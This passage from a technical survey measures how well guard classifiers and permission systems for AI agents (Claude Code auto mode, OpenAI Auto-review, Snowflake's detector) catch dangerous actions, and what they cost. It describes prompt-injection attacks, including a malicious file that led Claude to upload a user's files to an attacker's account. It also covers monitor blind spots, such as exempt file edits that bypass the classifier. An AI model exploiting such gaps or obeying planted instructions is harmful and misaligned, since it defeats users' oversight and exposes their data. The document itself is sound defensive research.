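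The trouble seems to come from partial consent. *Ajar* (2026) measured auto mode inside Claude Code and reports that it allowed every call presented when the user had given the instruction to make it. (Anthropic says the classifier should now never approve some actions, such as sending secrets outside.) Vague requests are harder to interpret, for people too. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), three people judged whether an agent had permission for each of 106 changes in simulated office tasks. They answered "unsure" in 75 of their 318 judgements, and 28 of the changes had no majority for either yes or no. A classifier trained or prompted to copy human judgement would have no clear answer to copy in those cases.

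### How people compare

For most developers, the alternative to a classifier is their own attention, so the 17% miss rate is best judged against how often people miss dangerous commands. To measure this, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers, through a research vendor, to work on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew it was an evaluation but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it.

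| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 | 1,053 |

Anthropic published the totals and the two cells where the verdicts differed, and the other cells can be calculated by subtraction. Asking the tester as well as the classifier would have stopped only 6 more commands, or 0.6% of the total. The testers became less careful during a session, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's block rate didn't change with the length of the session.

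The testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose, so a developer with access to a live database would probably be more careful. But even someone who stopped three times as many commands as the testers did would have stopped only about 41%, compared with the classifier's 89%. The commands in the study were clearly dangerous, and many overeager actions are not. The study is therefore better evidence that people approve prompts without reading them than that the classifier would catch 89% of dangerous actions in real work. It also doesn't report how many safe commands the classifier blocked.

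Anthropic also looked at real use in May and June 2026. It had a model grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages also depend on what the safety systems flagged.

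Anthropic says auto mode is arguably a step backwards for people who do read each command, and doesn't recommend it as a replacement for careful review of high-stakes systems.

### Tests with attackers

Apollo Research, an AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to improve the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings. Apollo then retested the classifier, including on attacks it had never shared with Anthropic.

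Across the shared and unshared attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The unshared attacks are the fairer test because Anthropic hadn't studied them. The improved classifier caught about half of the unshared attacks it had missed before, but it missed about 2% of those it had caught. If it had originally missed 12% of the unshared attacks too, it would now miss about 8% of them. The improvement therefore seems to extend beyond the attacks Anthropic had studied.

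Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection. The firm wrote 72 scenarios with planted text meant to make the agent do something irreversible, such as leak data or commit fraud, and ran each one 10 times. With auto mode on, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5.

The result is weak evidence of how well the classifier works, because the models resisted nearly all the attacks without it. With permission checks switched off, the average attack success rate was 0.09%, which is 2 successes in 2,160 attempts if the average covers 720 attempts on each of the three models. Auto mode had almost nothing left to stop, so the test can't distinguish an excellent classifier from a mediocre one. Trajectory Labs had also developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and didn't adapt them to auto mode.

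Willison (2026), a programmer who often writes about prompt injection, responded that he wanted more independent confirmation. On 27 August, in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, he reported that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack on auto mode that Rehberger says works 80% of the time. One successful attack doesn't give an overall failure rate, but it shows that zero successes in 720 attempts didn't mean every attack would fail.

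### An independent test of ambiguous requests

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) report the least favourable results in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They wrote 128 requests for routine maintenance, such as cancelling old jobs on a computing cluster. The user is honest and there is no attacker, but the system also contains very similar items that the agent must leave alone. For example, a request to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" covers the user's own job for that ticket but not a colleague's.

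Claude Code, using Sonnet 4.6, ran the tasks in auto mode inside closed containers. Ji and colleagues then classified all 253 actions that changed something. They counted an action as unsafe if, under fixed rules about ticket, owner and environment, it affected any item outside the request. Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142 unsafe actions, a miss rate of 81.0% (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%).

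The table shows results for each task separately. The column for checked actions leaves out file edits, which never reached the classifier. The counts for each task in that column are derived from the paper's breakdown of the missed edits.

| Task | Unsafe actions missed | Missed among those the classifier checked | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel cluster jobs | 17 of 32 | 15 of 30 | 6 of 57 |
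| Delete stored files | 78 of 84 | 29 of 35 | 1 of 4 |
| Delete code branches | 17 of 22 | 17 of 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Restart services | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 13 of 40 |
| All | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |

Part of the gap between 81% and Anthropic's 17% comes from actions that never reached the classifier. In one example, the agent tried to cancel another person's job with the usual command, and the classifier blocked it. Removing the same job from "jobs.json" had the same effect in the test environment, but auto mode allowed it without a check because it was an edit inside the project folder. Of the 253 actions, 93 were edits like this, and 51 of those were unsafe. The agent often used the file editor because it couldn't find the expected command, and it wasn't trying to evade the classifier.

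The test environment probably makes this problem look more common than it is, because deleting a line from a local file wouldn't normally cancel a job on a real cluster. Ji and colleagues argue that the gap would still matter for projects that keep the configuration of live systems in files. An edit to one of those files can change what the next deployment does, although the deployment command itself would usually go to the classifier.

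However, the exemption for edits explains only a small part of the difference. On the 160 actions the classifier did check, it missed 70.3% of the unsafe ones and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones. The type of task also matters, because more than half of the unsafe actions came from deleting stored files, where the classifier did worst. Without that task, the overall miss rate would be 64%, still far above 17%.

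Ambiguity is probably the main reason for the rest. The classifier has to know who owns each job or branch to judge these actions correctly, but that information is usually in the tool results that Claude Code removes. Ji and colleagues suspect that the classifier relies on how broad a command looks. It rarely stopped the deletion of one specific branch that belonged to someone else, but it was more likely to stop a command with several targets. The miss rate was 94.4% for requests that named a single item and 77.6% for the broadest requests, though differences in the mix of tasks account for part of the gap.

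The classifier also blocked actions more readily on live systems than on development systems. Its false positive rate rose from 9.2% to 34.8%, while its miss rate fell only from 88.1% to 74.7%. Overall, the agent completed 32.8% of the tasks safely with auto mode, barely more than the 29.7% it completed safely with no permission checks. The rate improved only for restarting services, from 43.8% to 59.4%. It didn't change for jobs and branches, and it fell from 21.9% to 18.8% for stored files.

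Ji and colleagues stress that their 81% miss rate isn't directly comparable to Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. The rate should be lower for a developer whose requests are usually specific, and might be closer to 81% for one who shares a cluster with colleagues and gives vague instructions. A language model labeled the actions. A person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 44, and reversing the other six would lower the miss rate only to 79.6%.

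The test also dates from April 2026 and covers one model with one run per request. Anthropic's current default rules address the kind of mistake in this test. They block commands on a shared cluster that affect anything beyond the item the user named, and they stop the agent from deleting things it didn't create and the user didn't mention. But the classifier still has to detect when these rules apply, and most edits in the project folder still bypass it.

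### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI's Codex has a similar feature called Auto-review, but it depends more on a sandbox. Codex can read files, edit inside permitted folders and run local commands in the sandbox without review. When it needs to do more, such as access the internet, a second agent decides whether to allow the action.

The two companies made opposite choices about what the reviewer reads. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer receives relevant tool results and the messages that the agent has shown the user, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also look things up without changing anything. It could therefore check who owns a job before letting the agent cancel it, which auto mode's classifier can't do. But an attacker's text can reach the reviewer through the tool results.

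*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives OpenAI's own figures for an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted someone under manual approval. The automatic reviewer approved 713 of them and denied 7. After 4 of the denials Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other 3 it stopped to ask the user.

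On synthetic tests, the reviewer blocked 90.3% of overeager actions. It also blocked 99.3% of prompt-injected attempts to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. With deletion and tampering included, it blocked 90.2%. Trębacz and colleagues say many of the additional actions it missed weren't serious enough to block.

The 90.3% isn't directly comparable to the 83% recall of Anthropic's auto mode on real overeager actions, because OpenAI's cases were synthetic and the 83% comes from only 52 actions. The false positive rates aren't comparable either. OpenAI tested its reviewer on requests that users had already approved, and the reviewer approved 99.1% of them. If users approve prompts without reading them, some of the remaining 0.9% may have been correct denials.

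Trajectory Labs also ran its injection scenarios on Codex. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the agent, 19.03% of attacks succeeded without restrictions and 5.83% succeeded with Auto-review, a reduction of about 69%. Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, commissioned and published the test. Anthropic notes that OpenAI had since released a new version of Auto-review.

Trębacz and colleagues report that human and automated testers misled the reviewer into approving some commands. They also say that Auto-review isn't a defence against a model that hides its intentions, because such a model could write a harmless-looking request or do damage inside the sandbox.

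### Snowflake's trajectory detector

Snowflake, a cloud data company, monitors its internal agents with trajectory-level checks. Its detector looks for agents that exceed their task and for users who deliberately misuse an agent over many steps. A small model screens each trajectory, and a larger one examines suspicious ones using added information, such as the user's role and what the company has authorised them to do. The detector then sends a security administrator an alert with supporting evidence, rather than blocking commands.

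Snowflake's published figures mostly concern false alarms. In about 12,000 trajectories from ordinary engineering staff, the detector flagged three people. One alert was correct, because an agent had shut down a process for every user of a shared workspace. The other two were false alarms caused by software development that resembled network scanning. The company now processes about 18,000 trajectories a day and flags fewer than 0.2% of them, or at most about 36.

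Another trial covered about 6,000 sessions from staff who test the company's security. The first results showed risky activity by every participant, but the detector issued no alerts once it took into account what these people had permission to do. This is useful evidence that knowing someone's permissions prevents false alarms. It doesn't show that the detector would catch a tester who exceeded those permissions, and Snowflake gives no miss rate for either trial.

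## What do the checks cost over a long run, in delay, computing and wrongly blocked steps?

A guard classifier usually runs twice in a chat turn, once on the message and once on the reply. In a 50-step agent run, it makes 100 checks if it screens each step's tool call and tool result. Small classifiers add about 2 to 10 seconds to such a run, while a large model that judges every item adds more than two minutes.

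Developers can greatly reduce the delay and computing that checks add, but false alarms are harder to avoid. At the 0.4% false positive rate of Claude Code's auto mode, about a third of runs with 100 checks would contain at least one false alarm.

### Delay for one check and for a whole run

Chennabasappa and colleagues timed LlamaFirewall's scanners, *SingGuard-NSFA* reports timings for its own guard, and Yang timed AgentTrust and two alternatives. Yang's figures are medians. The A100 in the table is a data-centre graphics processor.

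| Guard | Delay per check | Hardware | Input |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentTrust, rules only | 1.7 ms | Apple M4 processor | One action |
| PromptGuard 2, 22M | 19.3 ms | A100 | 512 tokens |
| SingGuard, classification heads | 45–57 ms | A100 | One message |
| CodeShield, first scan | About 60 ms | Meta's production systems | Generated code |
| PromptGuard 2, 86M | 92.4 ms | A100 | 512 tokens |
| CodeShield, second scan | About 300 ms | Meta's production systems | Generated code |
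| AlignmentCheck with Llama 4 Maverick | 860 and 1,490 ms | – | Two steps of one AgentDojo run |
| DeepSeek-V3 as judge | 1,345 ms | Remote service, including network time | One action |
| NeMo Guardrails with DeepSeek-V3 | 3,558 ms | Remote service, including network time | One action |
| SingGuard, written analysis | 3.6–7.2 s | A100 | One message |

Most of the difference in delay depends on whether the guard generates text. SingGuard's models take about 50 ms to score a message, but several seconds to write an analysis of it. Checking for more risks adds little delay. Increasing the number of classification heads on the smallest model from 5 to 50,000 raised the delay only from 45 to 54 ms.

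The next table adds up these delays, assuming the checks run one after another. In the mixed set-up, PromptGuard 2 checks user messages and tool results, and DeepSeek-V3 checks replies and tool calls.

| Set-up | Chat turn, 2 checks | 50-step run, 100 checks |
|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard 2, 22M | 0.04 s | 1.9 s |
| PromptGuard 2, 86M | 0.18 s | 9.2 s |
| PromptGuard 2, 86M, and DeepSeek-V3 | 1.4 s | 72 s |
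| DeepSeek-V3 for both checks | 2.7 s | 135 s |
| SingGuard, written analysis | 7–14 s | 6–12 min |

If the agent needs 5 seconds per step, the run takes 250 seconds without a guard. The larger PromptGuard 2 model would add about 4%, and the mixed set-up about 29%.

These totals are probably too low for agents that read long texts. A 5,000-token web page would take about ten passes of 512 tokens, or 0.9 seconds with the larger PromptGuard 2 model if the passes run in sequence. A judge that reads the whole history also gets slower as the run goes on, but Yang timed the judge on single actions, so those timings leave out this slowdown.

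### What parallel checks, caching and exemptions save

Running two guards in parallel reduces their combined delay to that of the slower one, which saves little time if one is much slower than the other. For example, PromptGuard 2 and DeepSeek-V3 would take 1,345 ms in parallel, compared with 1,437 ms one after the other.

Running a guard in parallel with the agent's own model helps more. The model can start reading a tool result while the guard checks it, as long as the harness holds the next tool call until the verdict arrives. If the guard takes $g$ seconds and the model takes $m$ seconds to write its next call, the added delay falls from $g$ to $\max(0, g-m)$. A 92 ms check would then add no delay to a 5-second step. If the guard flags the result, the harness has to discard what the model wrote. The check on a tool call can't overlap with the call's execution, because the payment in the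 invoice example would already have gone out by the time the guard flagged it.

Parallel checks save time but no computing. Caching can save both, because a guard that reads the whole record goes over the same text again at every step. If each step adds $k$ tokens, the guard reads

$$k + 2k + \dots + nk = \frac{k\,n(n+1)}{2}$$

tokens over $n$ steps. With 500 tokens per step, a 50-step run produces a record of 25,000 tokens, but the guard reads 637,500.

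Yang simulated 100 sessions of 50 turns each. Without a cache, the judge processed a median of about 750,000 tokens per session. AgentTrust's cache reduced the median to about 96,000 and cut token use by 87% on average. In 89% of the calls, the cache sent the judge only the new text and a summary of the previous verdict.

That kind of cache can remove evidence. In a much longer version of the invoice run, the summary might mark everything so far as safe and omit the supplier's old account number. The judge would then have nothing to compare the new number with. Model providers offer a safer kind of cache, which stores the computation for the unchanged beginning of a prompt and reuses it, so the guard still has the whole record. Auto mode uses this method between its two stages.

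Exempting low-risk actions avoids all the delay and computing needed to check them. Auto mode doesn't check most file reads and edits in the project folder. If 30 of 50 tool calls were exempt, a judge that takes 1,345 ms per call would add 27 seconds to the run instead of 67. But the guard misses every harmful action that is exempt, as happened with the file edits in the stress test by Ji and colleagues (section 7).

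When Anthropic launched auto mode, it warned that the mode might slightly affect cost and delay. At the time, classifier calls counted towards users' token usage. According to *Claude Code Auto Mode*, this extra charge ended on 19 September 2026, when the classifier began to run on the server by default. Ending the charge doesn't by itself reduce the amount of computing.

### The cost of a cascade

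If a cascade's two classifiers cost $c_1$ and $c_2$ per item, and the first passes a share $p$ of items to the second, the average cost is

$$C = c_1 + p\,c_2.$$

Two-stage screening uses less computing than running the second classifier on everything if $p < 1 - c_1/c_2$. For example, a first stage that uses a third as much computing per item as the second saves computing overall if it escalates fewer than two thirds of items.

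In the first cascade that Cunningham and colleagues built, the first stage used about a third as much computing as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic. Setting $c_2$, the second stage's computing per check, to 1 gives an average of $0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43$ for the cascade. The first stage accounts for 77% of that, which matches the published share. Even with no escalation, the average would have been 0.33, so a large further saving required a first stage that used less computing.

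Cunningham and colleagues estimate that an activation probe on all layers of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many. With $c_1$ close to zero and 5.5% of traffic escalated, the formula gives 0.055, about an eighth of 0.43.

Cunningham and colleagues also published each system's computing overhead, on a scale where the first-generation pair of classifiers is 100. They report that the updated second stage alone cut the exchange classifier's overhead by a factor of three, which puts it at about 50.

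| System | Published overhead | Relative to second stage alone | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-generation pair | 100 | – | – |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | – | – |
| Updated second stage alone | About 50 | 1 | 1 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.56 | 0.43 |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 0.07 | 0.055 |

Both cascades use about 1.3 times the compute that the formula predicts, so one still uses about eight times as much as the other. Rounding could explain most of this excess. For example, if the updated second stage had cut compute by a factor of 2.5 instead of 3, the two ratios would be 0.46 and 0.058.

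The table also shows that much of the saving in computing came from newer models and software. The first cascade needed 5.4 times less computing than the exchange classifier, but the updated second stage on its own already needed three times less.

Anthropic's 2025 system added 23% to the computing needed to run the model. If the first-generation pair in this comparison had the same overhead, the final system would add about 0.8%.

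The formula also gives the average delay. CodeShield's first scan takes about 60 ms. About 10% of inputs need a second scan, which adds about 300 ms and brings their total to about 360 ms. The average is therefore roughly $60 + 0.1 \times 300 = 90$ ms.

Yang tested a similar-looking arrangement that saves much less. AgentTrust's rules blocked some actions, and DeepSeek-V3 checked all the others. The median delay on Yang's 630 scenarios was only 8.6 ms, but more than half of those scenarios were dangerous, and the rules settled most of them without the model. In ordinary work nearly every action is safe, so nearly all of them would go to the model, with a delay of about 1.6 seconds each.

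The second opinion did reduce missed attacks on that set from 6.4% to 0.3%, but it also raised the share of safe actions flagged from 2.1% to 4.8%. A normal cascade such as auto mode's has the opposite effect, missing more attacks but blocking fewer safe actions (section 7), because it blocks an action only if both stages flag it.

### False alarms over many checks

Let $f$ be the chance that a guard wrongly flags one harmless item. It lets that item through with probability $1-f$. If the errors are independent, it lets $n$ harmless items through with probability $(1-f)^n$, so the chance of at least one false alarm is

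$$1-(1-f)^n.$$

The table applies this to four rates: the 0.4% that Anthropic measured for auto mode, the 1% that tests of injection detectors often use, AlignmentCheck's 2.5% on Meta's smartphone test, and the 7.5% of safe actions that DeepSeek-V3 flagged in Yang's main test.

| False positive rate | 2 checks | 10 checks | 50 checks | 100 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 0.8% | 3.9% | 18% | 33% |
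| 1% | 2.0% | 9.6% | 39% | 63% |
| 2.5% | 4.9% | 22% | 72% | 92% |
| 7.5% | 14% | 54% | 98% | More than 99.9% |

Yang counts warnings about safe actions as false alarms, so some of DeepSeek-V3's false alarms wouldn't stop an agent. The prompt also greatly affects the false alarm rate. When Yang ran the same model through NeMo Guardrails with a different prompt, the model flagged 96.2% of the safe actions. This isn't a fair measure of what NeMo can do, because Yang adapted a check that NVIDIA designed for chat messages.

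Errors in a real run are unlikely to be independent. A developer who works with unusual tools may trigger one false alarm after another, while most developers get none. Suppose all of auto mode's false alarms fell in a tenth of sessions, where the rate was 4%. The overall rate would still be 0.4%, or an average of 0.4 false alarms per 100 checks. But only about 10% of 100-check sessions would have any false alarms, instead of the 33% expected if errors were independent, and those sessions would have about four each.

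Liu's test of PromptGuard 1 on AgentDojo (section 3) shows this kind of clustering. Tasks had an average of 3.5 harmless tool results, and the classifier wrongly flagged 31.9% of these results. If the errors had been independent, about 74% of tasks would have had at least one false alarm, but only 53.6% did. Some of the difference arises because the number of results varied between tasks.

Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that one customer found a denial, whether right or wrong, in about 10% of its session transcripts since mid-May 2026. If each checked action had an independent 0.4% chance of a false alarm, false alarms alone would produce that share in sessions of about 26 checked actions. Longer sessions with clustered errors would fit equally well, so we can't tell from this figure how strongly the errors cluster.

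### Misses over many checks

The same calculation applies to dangerous actions. If an agent attempts five separate overeager actions and the guard misses each with a probability of 17%, the chance that at least one gets through is

$$1-0.83^5 \approx 61\%.$$

Over five actions, the wide confidence interval around the 17% (section 7) becomes 38% to 83%.

Correlated errors change this result a lot. If the classifier mistakes a vague request for permission once, it may do so every time. In the extreme case, it would catch all five actions or miss all five. The chance of at least one getting through would then fall to 17%, but in those runs all five would get through.

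Some attacks need several steps to succeed, and blocking any one of them stops the attack, so many checks help. If each check has a 17% chance of missing a suspicious step and the errors are independent, an attack with three such steps would get through with a probability of $0.17^3$, or about 0.5%. If the errors are fully correlated, the probability would be 17%.

A developer can gain more from adding a different kind of guard than from adding another similar one. Cunningham and colleagues compared a probe with separate language models on recorded jailbreak attempts. The probe's scores were less correlated with one model's scores than two models' scores were with each other. Combining the probe with one model also stopped more attacks than combining the two models.

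### When dangerous actions are rare

How far to trust a single flag depends on how common dangerous actions are (section 1). If a share $\pi$ of actions is dangerous and the guard has recall $r$ and false positive rate $f$, its precision is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}.$$

If 1 action in 10,000 is dangerous, a guard with auto mode's recall of 83% and false positive rate of 0.4% would make about 0.83 correct blocks and 40 wrong ones per 10,000 actions. Only about 2% of its blocks would be correct.

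| Dangerous actions | Correct blocks per 10,000 actions | Wrong blocks per 10,000 actions | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 830 | 36 | 96% |
| 1 in 100 | 83 | 40 | 68% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.3 | 40 | 17% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.83 | 40 | 2% |

If 1 in 10,000 steps should be blocked, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.008% for half of the blocks to be correct. That is about one-fiftieth of auto mode's rate.

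High precision on a test set therefore means little by itself. In SingGuard's main set of requests, 46% are harmful, and the largest model's classification heads reach a precision of 94%. If 1 request in 10,000 were harmful, the same recall and false positive rate would give a precision of about 0.2%. Ordinary requests should cause fewer false alarms than SingGuard's harmless examples, which the team designed to resemble the harmful ones, but precision would still be far below 94%.

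Exempting some actions from review reduces wrong blocks as well as delay. If nine in ten actions were exempt and all the exempt ones were harmless, the dangerous share of the remaining actions would rise to 1 in 1,000. The guard would catch just as many dangerous actions but wrongly block about 4 harmless ones instead of 40. This is a large advantage of OpenAI's approach in Codex, where most actions stay inside the sandbox and need no review.

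A guard with low precision can still be worth using. If 1 in 10,000 actions is dangerous, the guard makes about 48 wrong blocks for each correct one. If each wrong block takes 10 seconds to resolve, the guard is worth using whenever a dangerous action would set work back by more than about 8 minutes, and deleting a production database would set it back far longer. If each wrong block lost an hour's work, the dangerous action would have to set work back by about 48 hours.

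### Letting the agent try again

The harm from a wrong block depends mostly on what the harness does next. In Meta's replay of AgentDojo runs (section 3), a single flag made the whole run count as failed. Under that rule, a false positive rate of 0.4% per check would cause about a third of runs with 100 independent checks to fail.

In auto mode, the agent can continue after a denial, and Anthropic reports that Claude usually finds a safer way to do the task or asks the user. A denial then typically adds one model call and one check. The results in *ToolSafe* (section 6) also support giving the agent feedback rather than ending the run.

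Retrying helps less if the guard repeats its mistake. Auto mode pauses after three blocks in a row. If errors were independent and occurred in 0.4% of checks, three wrong blocks in a row would almost never happen. But if a wrongly blocked agent had a 50% chance of being blocked again at each retry, about one in ten runs of 100 checks would pause. The other limit, twenty blocks in a session, matters less for false alarms, because reaching it at a 0.4% error rate would take about 5,000 checks on average.

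Retries also give a dangerous action more chances to get through. If an agent tries three versions of the same harmful command and the guard independently has a 17% chance of missing each one, there is a 43% chance that at least one gets through. A limit on consecutive blocks keeps the retries from continuing indefinitely. *Claude Code Auto Mode* reports that, since 22 September 2026, auto mode no longer retries an action that the check has declined. It denies the action once and explains why.

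## Which harms can a guard classifier not see, and what must other controls do?

A guard classifier can use only the information it receives. Sometimes an action is harmful because of a fact outside that input, such as who owns a file, and then even a very well-trained classifier can't reliably detect the harm. Other controls can supply the missing fact or make the harmful action impossible. Fixed rules work well where developers can describe the permitted behaviour in advance, and sandboxes limit the damage when every other check fails.

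### Why more training doesn't supply missing facts

Suppose 100 developers who share a computing cluster each ask an agent to cancel "my stale job", and the guard receives the request and the cancel command but nothing about who owns the job. In 90 cases the job belongs to the user, and in 10 it belongs to a colleague. If the guard's input $x$ is the same in all 100 cases, then

$$P(\text{flag} \mid x, \text{harmful}) = P(\text{flag} \mid x, \text{harmless}).$$

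Recall on these cases therefore equals the false positive rate. Training can teach the guard that people usually cancel their own jobs, so it allows all 100 commands and is right about 90 of them. It still can't identify the ten that cancel someone else's job, but looking up each job's owner would identify them.

A new template or a better list of harms can reduce the format and category errors described in section 5, but neither would help with harms the classifier cannot see. *CatchBench*, a benchmark for auditing agents, makes the same distinction by testing audits separately on the plan before a run, the partial record during it and the finished record afterwards.

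Sometimes the fact a guard needs is in the agent's record, but the harness doesn't show it to the guard, as with tool results in auto mode. In other cases, no record contains the fact. For example, even a guard that reads the whole invoice run from section 1 can't determine whether Harlow Print really changed banks, so someone has to phone and ask.

### Ownership and the state of outside systems

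Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an attack that a third party demonstrated on Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. Cowork ran in a virtual machine that could reach only approved internet addresses, including Anthropic's own service. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and the attacker's API key, a credential that identifies an account. Claude followed the instructions and used the key to upload the user's files to the attacker's account on Anthropic's service.

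This upload was a theft only because of who owned the key. Anthropic fixed this with a proxy that rejects every key except the one issued to that virtual machine, so nothing has to judge the content of the upload.

A guard may also need to know who is allowed to receive information. Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026), the two countries' AI safety institutes, found that agents often completed a task while accessing unnecessary data or disclosing it to the wrong people. If an agent emails a salary table to a colleague, a guard needs the company's access list to judge whether that colleague is allowed to see it.

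A guard may also miss harms that depend on the state of an outside system. Willison gives the example of a software package whose instructions tell the agent to run a tool called "fetch-model-files" before the tests. The command looks like routine setup, but the tool could steal any data it can reach. The guard receives the tool's name, not the code that the computer is about to download. Willison isn't sure how any version of auto mode could prevent this. Anthropic also warns that a remote tool's behaviour can change after a user has approved it, so inspecting it once isn't enough.

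### Harm divided among sessions or agents

Suppose a firm lets its agent place orders of up to £5,000 without approval. An attacker's emails lead the agent to order £4,000 of equipment from the same supplier in each of three sessions. A guard that keeps no record between sessions finds each order within the limit, and the firm spends £12,000. The result is the same if three agents place one order each. The handoff checks in section 7 wouldn't help, because none of these agents hands work to another.

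*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) tested a monitor that keeps a running record of the combined effects of an agent's actions and compares them with the user's restrictions. Within single runs of up to 15 actions, the monitor caught 86.2% of violations that emerged only from several steps together. It caught 20.0% without the running record and 63.8% when only part of the agent's activity was logged.

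To get similar protection across sessions, the firm would have to keep such a record outside any one session and give every guard access to it. The experiment doesn't test how well that would work over weeks of unrelated tasks.

### Instructions kept in memory

Many agents save notes for later sessions. In May, the firm's assistant might read an email with false bank details and save the line "Harlow Print's account number has changed". In June, the user asks it to pay Harlow Print, and the assistant uses the saved number. The record of the June session contains no email and no planted instruction, so a guard that checks only that session has little evidence of the fraud.

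An agent reloads any injection in its saved notes or project files each time it starts, and Anthropic expects more developers to need classifiers that check this material at startup. Such a classifier could catch an explicit order to ignore the user, but it would probably miss a false account number, which looks like any other saved fact. The harness could guard against this by storing the source of each note and refusing to take payment details from one that came from an email.

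### Screenshots and other non-text input

Some agents operate a computer through screenshots and mouse clicks. Their tool call might be "click at 640, 410", which could save a draft on one screen and delete an account on another. A guard that reads only the text of the call can't tell which will happen. Images can also contain planted instructions, and a text classifier such as PromptGuard 2 would miss these unless other software extracted the words first.

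A guard that accepts images, such as Llama Guard 4, can also check screenshots, but a screenshot may not show the fact that matters. *OSGuard* (2026) tests guards for agents that operate computers. The best guard judged 79.9% of single actions correctly, but performance dropped substantially on actions from runs where the danger depended on the state of the system. The same hazards had often misled the agents, so adding a guard may not change the outcome much.

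### Steps the agent leaves out

A guard that checks proposed tool calls has nothing to label when the agent omits a call. In an example from *GuardianAgentBench*, an agent makes a valid call to create a calendar event but fails to check for conflicts first.

Missing calls are a common type of failure. In a benchmark of 580 scenarios in areas such as email, finance and customer service, they account for 52–57% of the failures of GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, and just under half of those of Claude Opus 4.5.

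*GuardianAgentBench* also tests three checks that run before each tool call. They look for faulty arguments, skipped steps, and redundant or irrelevant calls, and give the agent feedback so it can try again. Without the checks, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 429 scenarios and failed 151. With them, it completed 30 of the 151 (19.9%) but failed 2 of the 429, a false positive rate of 0.5%. Adding safety instructions to the agent's prompt instead of using the checks improved its score by only 0.4 points.

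All three checks are guard classifiers because Claude Sonnet 4.5 carries them out, although the paper calls them rule-based and section 1 describes them as simple rules. The same model generated the scenarios and graded the results, which may favour the checks. Some of the 30 recovered scenarios might have succeeded on a second attempt without any check. The 0.5% rate is per scenario, and scenarios average only about two rounds of tool calls, so the rate would probably be higher for a 50-step run.

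These results are mainly evidence about ordinary tool errors. More than two thirds of the scenarios contain no deliberate disruption, and the rest include incomplete data and error messages as well as injections. Four fifths of the failures remained even with the checks in place. One reason may be that the checks run only when the agent proposes a call, so an agent that skips the last required step and answers the user never triggers them.

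A guard can compare an agent's run with a company's written procedure, if one exists. *PolicyGuide* (2026) describes a separate verifier that records the agent's progress through a workflow and tells the agent which required steps it hasn't done. An invoice workflow, for example, could require a phone call before anyone pays a new account. The guard could then detect a missing call, but only because the company had written the requirement down.

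### Permitted sequences as a state machine

Dang (2026), in *Enforcing Benign Trajectories*, takes this idea further by compiling permitted sequences of tool calls into a finite state machine. The machine is in one state at a time, and each permitted call moves it to the next:

$$q_{t+1} = \delta(q_t, a_t),$$

where $q_t$ is the current state and $a_t$ is the proposed call with its parameters. If the machine has no transition for that call, the harness blocks it. A simple machine for the invoice task might look like this.

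| Current state | Permitted call | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Search the inbox | Invoice found |
| Invoice found | Look up the supplier | Supplier found |
| Supplier found | Pay, if the account is on the approved list | Paid |

Dang builds the machine from verified records of harmless runs. All the expensive analysis happens beforehand, so a live check takes about 2.2 ms.

On Agent Security Bench (section 6), an average of 5.6% of attacks succeeded against the machine across five scenarios. In the three scenarios with structured workflows, 2.2% succeeded, compared with 12.8% against Aegis, a scanner that checks each call without memory of earlier ones. If both averages give each scenario equal weight, about 11% of attacks succeeded in the other two scenarios. The machine caused 2.0% of harmless tasks to fail.

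In another test, Dang spliced data-stealing calls into 1,000 sequences, and checking the order of calls stopped all but 14, which followed a permitted path. Limits on parameters stopped those 14, but with so few cases, the true rate at which such attacks get past the limits could be as high as 23%. Where the limits were loose and out of date, attackers could evade them 18% of the time by substituting synonyms. Dang concludes that the final protection comes from exact lists of permitted values for sensitive parameters.

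For example, in the invoice attack, the agent searches the inbox, looks up the supplier and pays. The machine allows this sequence, so only the list of approved accounts can stop the payment.

Even when payments are limited to approved accounts, the money can go to the wrong one. *NOMOS* (2026) compiles written policies into rules for tool calls. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, these rules reduced attack success from about 45% to zero by the benchmark's measure. But planted instructions still diverted some payments from the intended recipients to other known payees, although not to the attacker.

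### What the rules need in advance

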